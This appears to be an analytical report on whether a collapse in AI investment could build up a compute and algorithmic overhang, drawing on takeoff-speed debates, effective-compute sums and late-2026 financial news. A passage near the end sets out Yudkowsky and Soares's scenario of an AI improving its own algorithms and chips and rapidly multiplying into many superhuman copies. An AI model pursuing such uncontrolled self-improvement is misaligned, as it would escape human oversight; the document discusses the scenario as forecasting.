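# Could an AI investment bust create a new compute and algorithmic overhang?

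## What is an overhang, and how could an investment bust create one?

A compute overhang exists when companies could quickly make the largest AI training runs much larger. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the biggest use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Companies normally enlarge these runs step by step, as money and chips allow, so little overhang builds up.

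An investment bust could create an overhang. Suppose investors lose faith in AI and companies stop paying for very large training runs. Chipmakers keep selling more computation per dollar, and researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each computation, but for several years nobody combines these improvements at full scale. When investment returns, the first big model benefits from all of them at once and is far more capable than the last big model before the bust.

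Any step in this scenario might fail. For example, chips and methods might improve more slowly, because a bust would leave less money to develop them.

### Slow and fast takeoff

The jump matters mainly for its effect on "takeoff", the passage of advanced AI from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group that works on forecasting AI, compares two different ways of measuring the speed of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used elapsed time, calling takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic output, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

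Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's usual rate. So even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be drastic, and many such takeoffs would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Christiano's sense is the one that matters for arguments about the present boom. In a slow takeoff, AI has very large economic effects in the years before it causes explosive growth, so that growth continues a visible trend. In a fast takeoff, AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming in a short time. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

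A bust could blur the distinction between a slow takeoff and a fast one. AI might make a lot of money for some years, stall for several more, and then advance suddenly. This would look like a slow takeoff at first and a fast one later.

### Effective compute

The size of the leap can be measured as a change in model performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) arithmetic operations, where *f*ₕ represents the price-performance of the hardware. Those operations yield a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents the efficiency of the algorithms, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys a better model each year, provided there is enough training data.

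For rough sums about overhangs, a product is handier:

E = S × H × A

S is spending on the largest training run, in dollars. H is price-performance, the number of operations (FLOP) that a dollar buys. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year: if A is 3, one operation today does the work of three in the base year. S × H is training compute, the number of operations performed, and E is effective compute, the number that base-year methods would have needed for the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used essentially this split, dividing the growth of the largest experiments into cheaper hardware and more spending, then combining that growth with gains in algorithms. Effective compute is now standard enough that *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as its core input.

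A bust hits S directly. The overhang scenario assumes that H and A keep rising anyway. With invented round numbers, it goes like this:

| | S | H | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of the boom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last year of the bust | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Restart at the old budget | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The tenfold increase from the second row to the third comes entirely from restoring S, because the second row already includes the gains in H and A. Labs still made progress during the bust, ending it with twice their earlier effective compute on a tenth of their old budget. Pilz and colleagues use the term "access effect" for the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone watching small models during a bust would therefore see much of the improvement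 coming. Effective compute would go straight from 1 to 20 only if frontier training stopped altogether, so that the second row never happened.

Multiplying the three factors also makes them look independent, which they presumably aren't. Some better algorithms are discovered only in large runs, or help only in them, so a collapse in S would lower A too. E also measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a hard metric such as error on a test set, from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly. A twentyfold rise in E could therefore mean a mild improvement at some tasks and a complete change at others.

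### What people mean by "overhang"

The word has an older meaning, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve hardware waiting for something.

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave an early version of this idea in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will need all the hardware its makers can afford, leaving none for more copies, and growth from then on can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If the missing piece is instead an insight about software, chips keep getting cheaper until the insight comes, and there is then enough hardware to run many copies of the new system, or to run it much faster, almost immediately. Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang". He concluded that an early arrival would probably be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard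 to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

Bostrom later used the term in *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it similarly, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. This definition is about *running* AI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, add that if building an AI takes more computing power than running it, some overhang of this sort follows even without a bust, because the hardware that trained the system can run copies of it once training ends.

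A compute overhang is about *training* AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, defines it as the extent to which leading labs could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, especially by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ operations and a lab could promptly carry out one of 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. From here on, this report uses "compute overhang" in this sense and "hardware overhang" for the older one.

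The word "promptly" matters a lot there. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of what happens when a lab stops making its runs bigger and later resumes. In the first, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the stop and the lab catches up with it on resuming, which gives a full overhang. In the second, the lab carries on from where it left off at the old rate, so a two-year stop delays everything by two years and there is no overhang. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but says he doesn't know where.

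Stein-Perlman writes about legal limits on training. He mentions in passing that a rapid rise in funding or a fall in the cost of compute could also let labs scale up quickly, but he doesn't explore that possibility. A restart after a bust would combine the rise in funding with the fall in compute costs.

An algorithmic overhang is a stock of improved methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, uses its title for something close to this, a situation in which new algorithms use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. It cites a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for roughly 43,000. This shows how much room for improvement an algorithm can have, though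 the gains came over fifteen years and nobody was holding them back. In terms of E, the compute overhang left by a bust comes from H and from the part of S that investors have withdrawn, and it is multiplied by any algorithmic overhang, which comes from A.

### How bad does a bust have to be?

Newspapers use "bust" for any bad month on the stock market. Overhangs depend on spending, and spending and share prices can come apart. *What if the AI boom goes into reverse* (2026), a column in the Gulf Times, models three endings to the boom in capital spending. In the mildest, investment drops 4.5% and recovers, yet the US stock market falls by around 15% and European markets by more than 20%. In the middle case investment drops 6%, and the United States and Europe both probably go into recession. Shareholders would feel either of these keenly. Neither leaves much of a gap between the training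 runs that labs carry out and the ones they could carry out. (The third ending is a full crash like that of technology, media and telecoms shares after 2000.)

A downturn can have four degrees of severity. The first is a fall in share prices, which need not affect S if companies pay for their chips out of profits, but does if they depend on selling shares or borrowing. The second is slower growth in spending, where S and the size of the largest training runs still rise, but the frontier falls behind its previous trend. The third is a cut in S, and the fourth is a full halt, in which nobody trains frontier models.

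From here on, an "investment bust" means a lasting fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. The 50% threshold comes from Grunewald (2023), who used it in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* to define an AI winter, a period of years in which both funding for AI and interest in it are low. He put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. The definition here also requires the fall to last because the threshold alone is a generous test for a winter. By his count, corporate investment in AI fell 49% from 2014 to 2015, but few people remember 2015 as a disaster for the field.

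The identity gives a first estimate of how long improvements in H and A would take to offset a fall in S. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that H has recently improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year and A by a factor of 3. If both rates held, H × A would double in roughly six months, enough to offset a halving of S. Offsetting a 90% cut would take around twenty months. Even after a bust that easily meets Grunewald's threshold, labs might therefore be training better models than before within a year or two.

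Applying his number requires care because global AI investment and the budget of the largest training run can change by different amounts. A company short of money might protect its flagship model and cancel everything else, or it might drop the flagship first because it is the largest single bill and brings in nothing until it is finished. Total investment could fall by half in either case.

### Why a bust differs from a legal pause

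Most writing about overhangs concerns governments that deliberately stop AI development. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a scenario in which the US executive branch tells companies to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would enforce a similar limit through modified hardware, chip tracing and regulation. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce this pause by making companies use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models for customers.

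Under that last rule a lab keeps its chips, its customers and its income. The economist Li Gan has worked out what this implies. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab's compute grows at a fixed rate G whatever the lab does with it:

K(t) = K₀e^(Gt)

At full speed the lab devotes a share x₀ of this to research on stronger models. If it starts τ months late, its compute has grown by a factor of e^(Gτ), so it can follow the same path of research with a share of only x₀e^(−Gτ). In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months and x₀ is one half. After a year's delay compute has quadrupled, so the lab needs only one eighth of it to follow the original path. The overhang is the surplus compute, which lets the lab move faster than it would have done originally if it still puts the full half into research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the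 same model, states the assumption that installed compute keeps growing "whatever the lab does".

Installed compute probably doesn't grow in a bust. If G is zero, e^(−Gτ) equals 1, so the late lab still needs half of its compute and has gained nothing by waiting. If chips break and nobody replaces them, G is negative and the lab is worse off. In the kind of pause Gan models, new machines are already in data centres and ready to use when the pause ends. After a bust, labs have whatever companies built before it, and they would have to order, pay for and install any better machines before training on them.

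The same goes for the other inputs. A lab under a pause can keep its researchers, run small experiments and plan the next big model. A bust cuts funding for salaries, experimental compute, chip orders and power contracts all at once. It also has no set end date. Stein-Perlman lists ways a legal ceiling might end suddenly, including an expiry date, a condition being met, a repeal and a court ruling. Labs can prepare for some of these, but a company that can't meet its payroll can't hold out until investors regain confidence.

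On the other hand, a bust doesn't prohibit anyone from training frontier models. Any government, or any company with its own profits, can keep training them, and even one that does so uses up much of the overhang as it forms. Training would stop completely only if every large spender withdrew, whereas a legal pause only requires developers to obey the law. A bust therefore looks like a weaker source of overhang than a pause of the same length, except that a government can lift a legal limit gradually, while after a bust the first developer to raise the money can start as large a training run as the available chips allow.

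## Why has the AI boom been taken as evidence for a slow takeoff?

People have taken the AI boom as evidence for a slow takeoff because of two separate arguments, which they often conflate. The impact argument is that if takeoff is slow, AI should make enormous amounts of money before it causes explosive growth, and it already makes a lot. The slack argument is that AI companies already spend so much on training runs that they have little room to make them suddenly larger. Either argument could hold without the other, since AI might earn trillions of dollars while labs train on a fraction of what they could afford, or labs might spend all they have on products that few people buy.

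### The impact argument

Paul Christiano put numbers on the impact argument in 2023. On the slow view, he wrote, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before explosive growth. On the fast view, they will earn less, but it is unclear how much less. Christiano guessed at a range from $10 million a year, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, which spans six factors of ten. He supposed that a believer in fast takeoff would think revenue just before takeoff equally likely to fall within any of the six.

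Now suppose revenue reaches $1 billion a year and no takeoff has happened. Two of the six factors of ten have gone by, so the fast view gave this outcome a probability of only 4/6. The slow view gave it a probability of about 1. The ratio of the two is 3/2, and that is how far the odds should shift towards slow takeoff. At $100 billion four of the six have gone by, the fast view's probability is 2/6, and the ratio is 3. For revenue of R dollars a year, the general formula is

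ratio = 6 / (13 − log₁₀R)

Someone who initially gave slow takeoff a 50% chance would raise that to 60% once revenue reached $1 billion and to 75% once it reached $100 billion. Someone who started at 20% would be at 43% by the $100 billion mark. Revenue growth is therefore evidence for a slow takeoff, but it wouldn't persuade a firm sceptic.

It also seems suspicious that revenue can only count in favour of slow takeoff. Christiano agreed that it can only count that way, but thought this was harmless. If Alice expects the world to end at noon and Bob thinks it could end at any moment before noon, every quiet minute counts against Bob, and only the world ending before noon can count in his favour.

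### Has AI really earned that much?

Christiano expected general AI systems to earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later, but they earned much more. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026.

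Annualised revenue is an informal measure that scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so the figure needs checking. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives nearly the same total, about $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That combines over $40 billion for OpenAI in August with a reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. Anthropic's actual sales are consistent with its run rate. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026), or $68 billion over a full year at that pace. That is between the July figure and the $81 billion run rate reported for the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

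Adding the two companies' revenues together mixes two accounting methods. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that this is why investors saw a figure of $70 billion for OpenAI when its own method gave $50 billion. Christiano had warned that revenue depends on unimportant accounting questions and that cost might be a more reliable measure. The discrepancy hardly affects his calculation because the scale is logarithmic. An extra $20 billion on top of $100 billion raises the ratio from 3 to 3.1.

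Growth has since become uneven. OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Adding Anthropic's October figure brings the total to about $130 billion and the ratio to 3.2.

The milestone is real, but most of what the slow view predicts hasn't happened yet. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Revenue can also grow without any progress in AI, as more people adopt existing models, and You and Bye think it would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. They calculate that if revenue tripled every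 year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. Either growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the economy, and present revenue is consistent with both outcomes.

### Are language models the right thing to count?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), rejected the first step of Christiano's calculation. AGI is AI with the broad ability of a human mind to learn and work things out. Byrnes thinks that fast takeoff is likely and that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, aren't an early form of AGI. His belief in fast takeoff therefore implies nothing about how much money language models will make. Similarly, he argued, the law of conservation of energy doesn't imply a half-life for tritium. It would be silly to treat the law as a prediction that spreads probability evenly over a log scale of possible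 half-lives, then lower one's confidence in the law when someone measures the actual value.

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed can't be so separate from what happens before takeoff. He argued that if language models transform the world before AGI arrives, that is a slow takeoff, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect language models to level off before that point and have some view about where. Byrnes suggested they might become as important as the internet or the printing press, but no more so. Christiano asked why $1 trillion a year should be possible and $10 trillion impossible.

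Byrnes also thought the early milestones were too easy. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that it had therefore long been obvious that AI short of AGI could earn $1 billion a year, and that reaching a milestone everyone expected was no evidence either way. Christiano disagreed that it was obvious. He hadn't taken for granted that a system trained to imitate human text would handle customer support or write useful code, and he had raised his probability from 25% to 50% that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world.

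Much of this dispute comes down to the range over which the fast view spreads its bets. Christiano's method gives quite different answers for different ranges:

| Revenue just before a fast takeoff | Ratio at $1 billion | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
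| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is Christiano's original range, and the second uses a higher upper limit he was willing to grant. The third leaves out the revenue that Byrnes considered obvious. The last row is for someone confident that language models will earn at least $1 trillion before levelling off, who has learned nothing from the boom so far. Christiano's reply to Byrnes still applies to this person, who would have to change their mind quickly between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. But the factor of 3 comes from one reasonable range, and a different range can give a different factor.

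In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes still doesn't expect language models to scale to superintelligence, and expects a different, "brain-like" kind of AI to get there instead. In 2023 he guessed that language models would level off at mainly assisting smart people, because they couldn't keep inventing new concepts and building on them without going astray. That guess looks weaker now, because by October 2026, as Todd recounts, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But even if language models don't level off there, a different kind of AI could still overtake them suddenly.

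Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which begins with his comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he grants that a slightly worse AI will precede any very powerful one, but denies that its effect on the world must be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical and produced hardly any power. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer didn't simply fly 80% slower. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as humans but far less than a tenth of our impact. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends the world.

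Christiano argues that the chimpanzee example differs from AI because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful. He therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that a small change to a brain can open up a huge range of new abilities at once.

The revenue record offers some support for each of their views. Companies have sold one generation of imperfect models after another, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, the sort of build-up Christiano predicted. But You and Bye also describe what look like thresholds. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model before ChatGPT, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye suggest that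 the acceleration in 2026 may similarly have happened because AI agents that write software became good enough to be worth paying for. These were steep rises in a small industry, and nobody knows whether a much larger rise lies ahead.

### The slack argument

The slack argument began as a reason to build AGI soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI followed by a slow takeoff. He thought an early arrival would make coordination between developers easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

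Hadshar and Lintz, who had no connection with OpenAI, tried to make the strongest case they could for an early, slow takeoff, though neither fully believed it. They agreed that a late, slow takeoff would be even safer, but argued that waiting makes a slow takeoff harder to achieve. An overhang might build up during a moratorium on large training runs, or after a breakthrough in computing technology or a sudden increase in the money available for compute. They also argued that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly and regulators can respond to systems that exist. A leading lab might therefore do better to use up any overhang as it appears, even if AGI then comes sooner.

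In 2023 this argument had an obvious weakness. Labs were far from the limits of the world's chip industry, so if AGI had arrived in the next few years, there would still have been a lot of room to scale up. The boom has since used much of that room. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes how much slack there was before ChatGPT. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work already happened on computers. Newman calls all of this "overhang", a broader sense of the term than the one used here.

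According to Newman, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022 and now doubles every seven months. (Growth must have been faster at first, since doubling every seven months throughout would have multiplied capacity by less than 200.) Demand has grown faster still. Providers are tightening usage limits, and the rental price of the H100, a four-year-old AI chip, has begun to rise sharply after a period of decline. Newman cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's production of memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. He also reports the conventional view that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, and that computing capacity will then be unable to keep growing at its present rate.

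The chip shortage is the best evidence for the slack argument, because a lab can't quickly buy a hundred times more compute if nobody has it to sell. But a shortage doesn't rule out a compute overhang. Newman attributes the shortage to the use of AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request, so many of the busy chips are running models for customers. A lab could use some of those chips for training instead. If its largest training run used a tenth of its compute, it could in principle make the next one ten times larger by turning its customers away, though the lost sales are a reason to expect labs not to do this.

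Building more chips is also an odd way to reduce an overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It site, say that Altman's rush to build far more computing hardware showed his argument to be hollow. His defenders can answer that chips add no unused capacity if labs use them as soon as they arrive, and that developers then learn from each increase in scale. That answer addresses compute overhang, but not the older idea of a hardware overhang. If the missing piece is a new algorithm, as Byrnes believes, every data centre built during the boom adds hardware that could run it as soon as someone finds it, so the same spending would enlarge the hardware overhang while reducing the compute overhang.

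### Could AI jump with every chip in use?

Yudkowsky and Soares's more basic objection is that intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next but very quick by the standards of evolution, and industrialisation was quicker still. Other animals had no time to adapt to either. If running one copy of an AI took a large part of the world's computing power, there would be no idle hardware, so on the slack argument there should be no sudden jump. But this AI might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards the world might have a thousand AIs, each smarter than any human and thinking thousands of times faster. They argue that there is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human uses about as much power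 as a large light bulb.

Effective compute is E = S × H × A, and the slack argument limits how quickly S can rise, because labs already spend so much. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that improves A first and H later, which high spending can't rule out. How likely this is depends on how far and how fast an AI could improve its own methods, and the comparison with a light bulb shows only that physics leaves room for it. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about thresholds, the slack argument covers only one cause of a jump, a sudden increase in the compute that labs use.

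The slack argument covers even that cause only while the spending lasts. Labs that spend as much as they can afford on training in 2026 leave little slack that year, but if their budgets collapsed in 2028 while chips and methods kept improving, slack could build up again. If investment then recovered, that would be one of the sudden increases in money for compute that Hadshar and Lintz warned about. After a bust, the revenue AI had already earned would still support the impact argument, but the slack argument depends on a premise that Altman left unstated, that spending stays high until transformative AI arrives.

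## Could AI spending collapse before transformative AI arrives?

AI spending could collapse before transformative AI arrives, because companies now pay for much of it with borrowed money and lenders have become warier. So far, only share prices and fundraising have fallen. In late 2026 companies were still increasing their spending, and forecasters expected slower growth over the next two years rather than a decline. Frontier training looks unlikely to stop completely, since some of the companies doing it could keep paying for it without new investors.

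### How would a market correction become a halt in training?

A fall in share prices could stop frontier training only indirectly, through its effects on the companies that finance, build and rent out data centres.

The trouble starts when a company's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment, exceeds the cash its operations bring in, making its free cash flow negative. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found this happened in 2026 to most of the American "hyperscalers", the giant cloud providers. The ECB also cited forecasts that the biggest American technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

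Companies are borrowing to cover the AI spending that their profits can't. Morgan Stanley projects that they will issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). This gives lenders a say in how much gets built. A company that builds out of profits can ignore its share price for years, but one that borrows has to satisfy lenders every time it needs more money.

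Lenders can then charge higher interest rates, which matter most to the "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI chips and rent them out. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years. At 8% interest it pays about $2.5 billion a year, and at 16% about $3.1 billion. If renting out the chips brings in $2.8 billion a year after running costs, the company can make its payments at 8% but defaults at 16%.

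The example is invented, but Minevich notes that the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds did pass 16% in October. A high yield on old bonds doesn't raise the interest CoreWeave pays on them, but it indicates what a new loan would cost, and a neocloud needs new loans to buy the next generation of chips. Lenders can also currently get nearly 5% a year from the US government, so they have little reason to accept much risk for 8%.

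If weaker firms failed, the damage could spread because AI companies finance one another. Chipmakers invest in AI developers, which buy their chips. Cloud providers invest in the same developers, which promise to spend billions on cloud services, and lenders rely on those promises when they finance new data centres. Minevich gives the example of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would owe the money just as it lost a major buyer. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

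Large buyers would then cut their orders because they would have lost some customers, their shareholders would want cash back, and failed firms' chips would be for sale.

Training budgets would probably fall last, because training runs use chips already installed, and a lab with a long contract for computing capacity must pay for it even if it trains nothing. Cancelling a data centre planned for 2029, by contrast, saves money without affecting the models of 2027.

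The delay could be long, because each year's investment adds to a stock of machines that last for years. Morgan Stanley expected companies to add 32 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity in 2027, up 48%, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. That implies about 22 GW of additions in 2026. If additions halved in 2027 instead of growing, companies would still install about 11 GW, and total capacity would rise unless they retired more than that.

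This order isn't guaranteed. A lab that pays for training with investors' money might have to stop training soon after investors stop funding it, even if the world still has plenty of working chips.

### What went wrong in autumn 2026?

The first steps on this path have already happened. On 14 October, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026, *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*). It put about $3.5 trillion of the spending at risk of write-downs, in which owners record their data centres as worth less than they paid for them (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*).

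Gartner's comparison is a harsher test than it looks, because a data centre finished in 2030 counts fully as spending but earns nearly all of its revenue later. Any fast-growing industry that builds in advance will show a shortfall on this measure, even if its investments eventually pay off. The estimate shows how long investors may have to wait for returns, which is a problem mainly for companies whose loans fall due sooner.

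Those companies were already in difficulty. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reports that shares in specialist data-centre and cloud firms fell heavily that week after Barclays downgraded them. Borrowing had slowed even earlier. Global AI debt issuance fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One data-centre executive told the Financial Times that financing a data centre had become "much harder". Parekh still expects the industry to build what it has planned, but more slowly.

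The sell-off spread in November. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the fall in technology shares two days after the US midterm elections, in which voters rejected data centres, as the worst since the pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a personal scandal. The following week the Nasdaq fell another 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and Nvidia's shares fell 23%. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4% (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026).

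President Trump blamed the election for the slide in AI shares. MacCarthy and Klaus disagree, pointing out that the shares had already fallen sharply in October, when investors realised that revenue was unlikely to match the scale of investment. The cause affects how soon investment could recover. If the main obstacle is opposition to data centres, the money still exists and could return quickly once companies find places to build, whereas if it is revenue, investors have to wait for revenue to grow. The timing supports MacCarthy and Klaus's account of how the slide began, though the election seems to have made it much worse.

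Some prices have recovered. Nvidia's shares rose sharply on 23 November when its board reinstated Huang. Anthropic had gone public four days earlier and raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, Forlini reported. Investors were therefore still willing to put very large sums into a leading lab in the middle of a general sell-off of AI shares.

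### Has actual spending fallen?

There is no sign yet that total spending on AI infrastructure has fallen. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and most of it came from other companies' spending on AI. The quarter ended before the November sell-off, so the figure doesn't reflect buyers' reaction to it. But the quarter came after the summer's fall in debt issuance, which evidently hadn't stopped companies from buying chips.

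Forecasts for the whole of 2026 are just as strong. In October, the research firm TrendForce expected nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to raise their combined capital spending by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by another 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had previously forecast 50% growth for 2027.

Since then other forecasters have cut theirs. The biggest cut came in December, when Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, reduced its forecast of the neoclouds' capital spending to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. 何 (2026), in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*, attributes the cut to problems with construction, financing and permits, high government bond yields, and weaker credit markets. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for Microsoft's data-centre spending by only 11%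 and for Amazon's by 2%.

In November, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, lowered its forecast for global spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the leading labs, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of American data centres.

All these forecasts still show growth:

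| Forecaster | Published | What it measures | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Capital spending of nine cloud companies | 60% | not given |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | Data-centre capacity added in the year | 48% | 21% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | December 2026 | Capital spending of hyperscalers and neoclouds | about 40% | 7–9% |

The rows measure different things, so growing pessimism doesn't explain all the differences between them. On Bloomberg Intelligence's numbers, spending in 2028 would still be about 50% above its 2026 level. But growth of 7–9% is low enough that a moderate disappointment in 2028 could turn it into a decline. Apollo's chief economist also thinks growth in the big cloud companies' AI spending may have peaked, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026).

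Global AI funding fell 57% in six months, according to Minevich, from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. These figures do not yet establish a bust by Grunewald's 50% threshold, because it refers to investment over a whole year and a few huge deals can dominate a quarter. Companies can also spend money months after raising it. Anthropic's offering alone was worth nearly four-fifths of the third-quarter total. Still, money raised now pays for data centres later, so spending would eventually fall if fundraising stayed low.

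### Who would keep training after a crash?

Trouble at the weakest companies would have a limited effect on total construction. Morgan Stanley expected four companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) to build about 85% of the capacity added in 2027, or roughly 27 GW. If these four kept to their plans and everyone else built nothing, the industry would still add more capacity in 2027 than it did in 2026.

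Hyperscalers might not keep to their spending plans, since most now spend more cash than they bring in. But negative free cash flow is a much smaller problem for Google than for a neocloud. If lenders stopped lending to Google, it could still spend the cash from its advertising and cloud businesses. It would have to build more slowly and choose between projects, but it could keep training its own frontier models.

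Independent labs rely more on investors, but they now have large revenues too. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, has estimated that revenue of $40–80 billion could sustain 2–4 GW of training compute, or 1 GW for every $20 billion. On this estimate, OpenAI's revenue of roughly $50 billion a year could sustain about 2.5 GW, and Anthropic's $81 billion could sustain about 4 GW.

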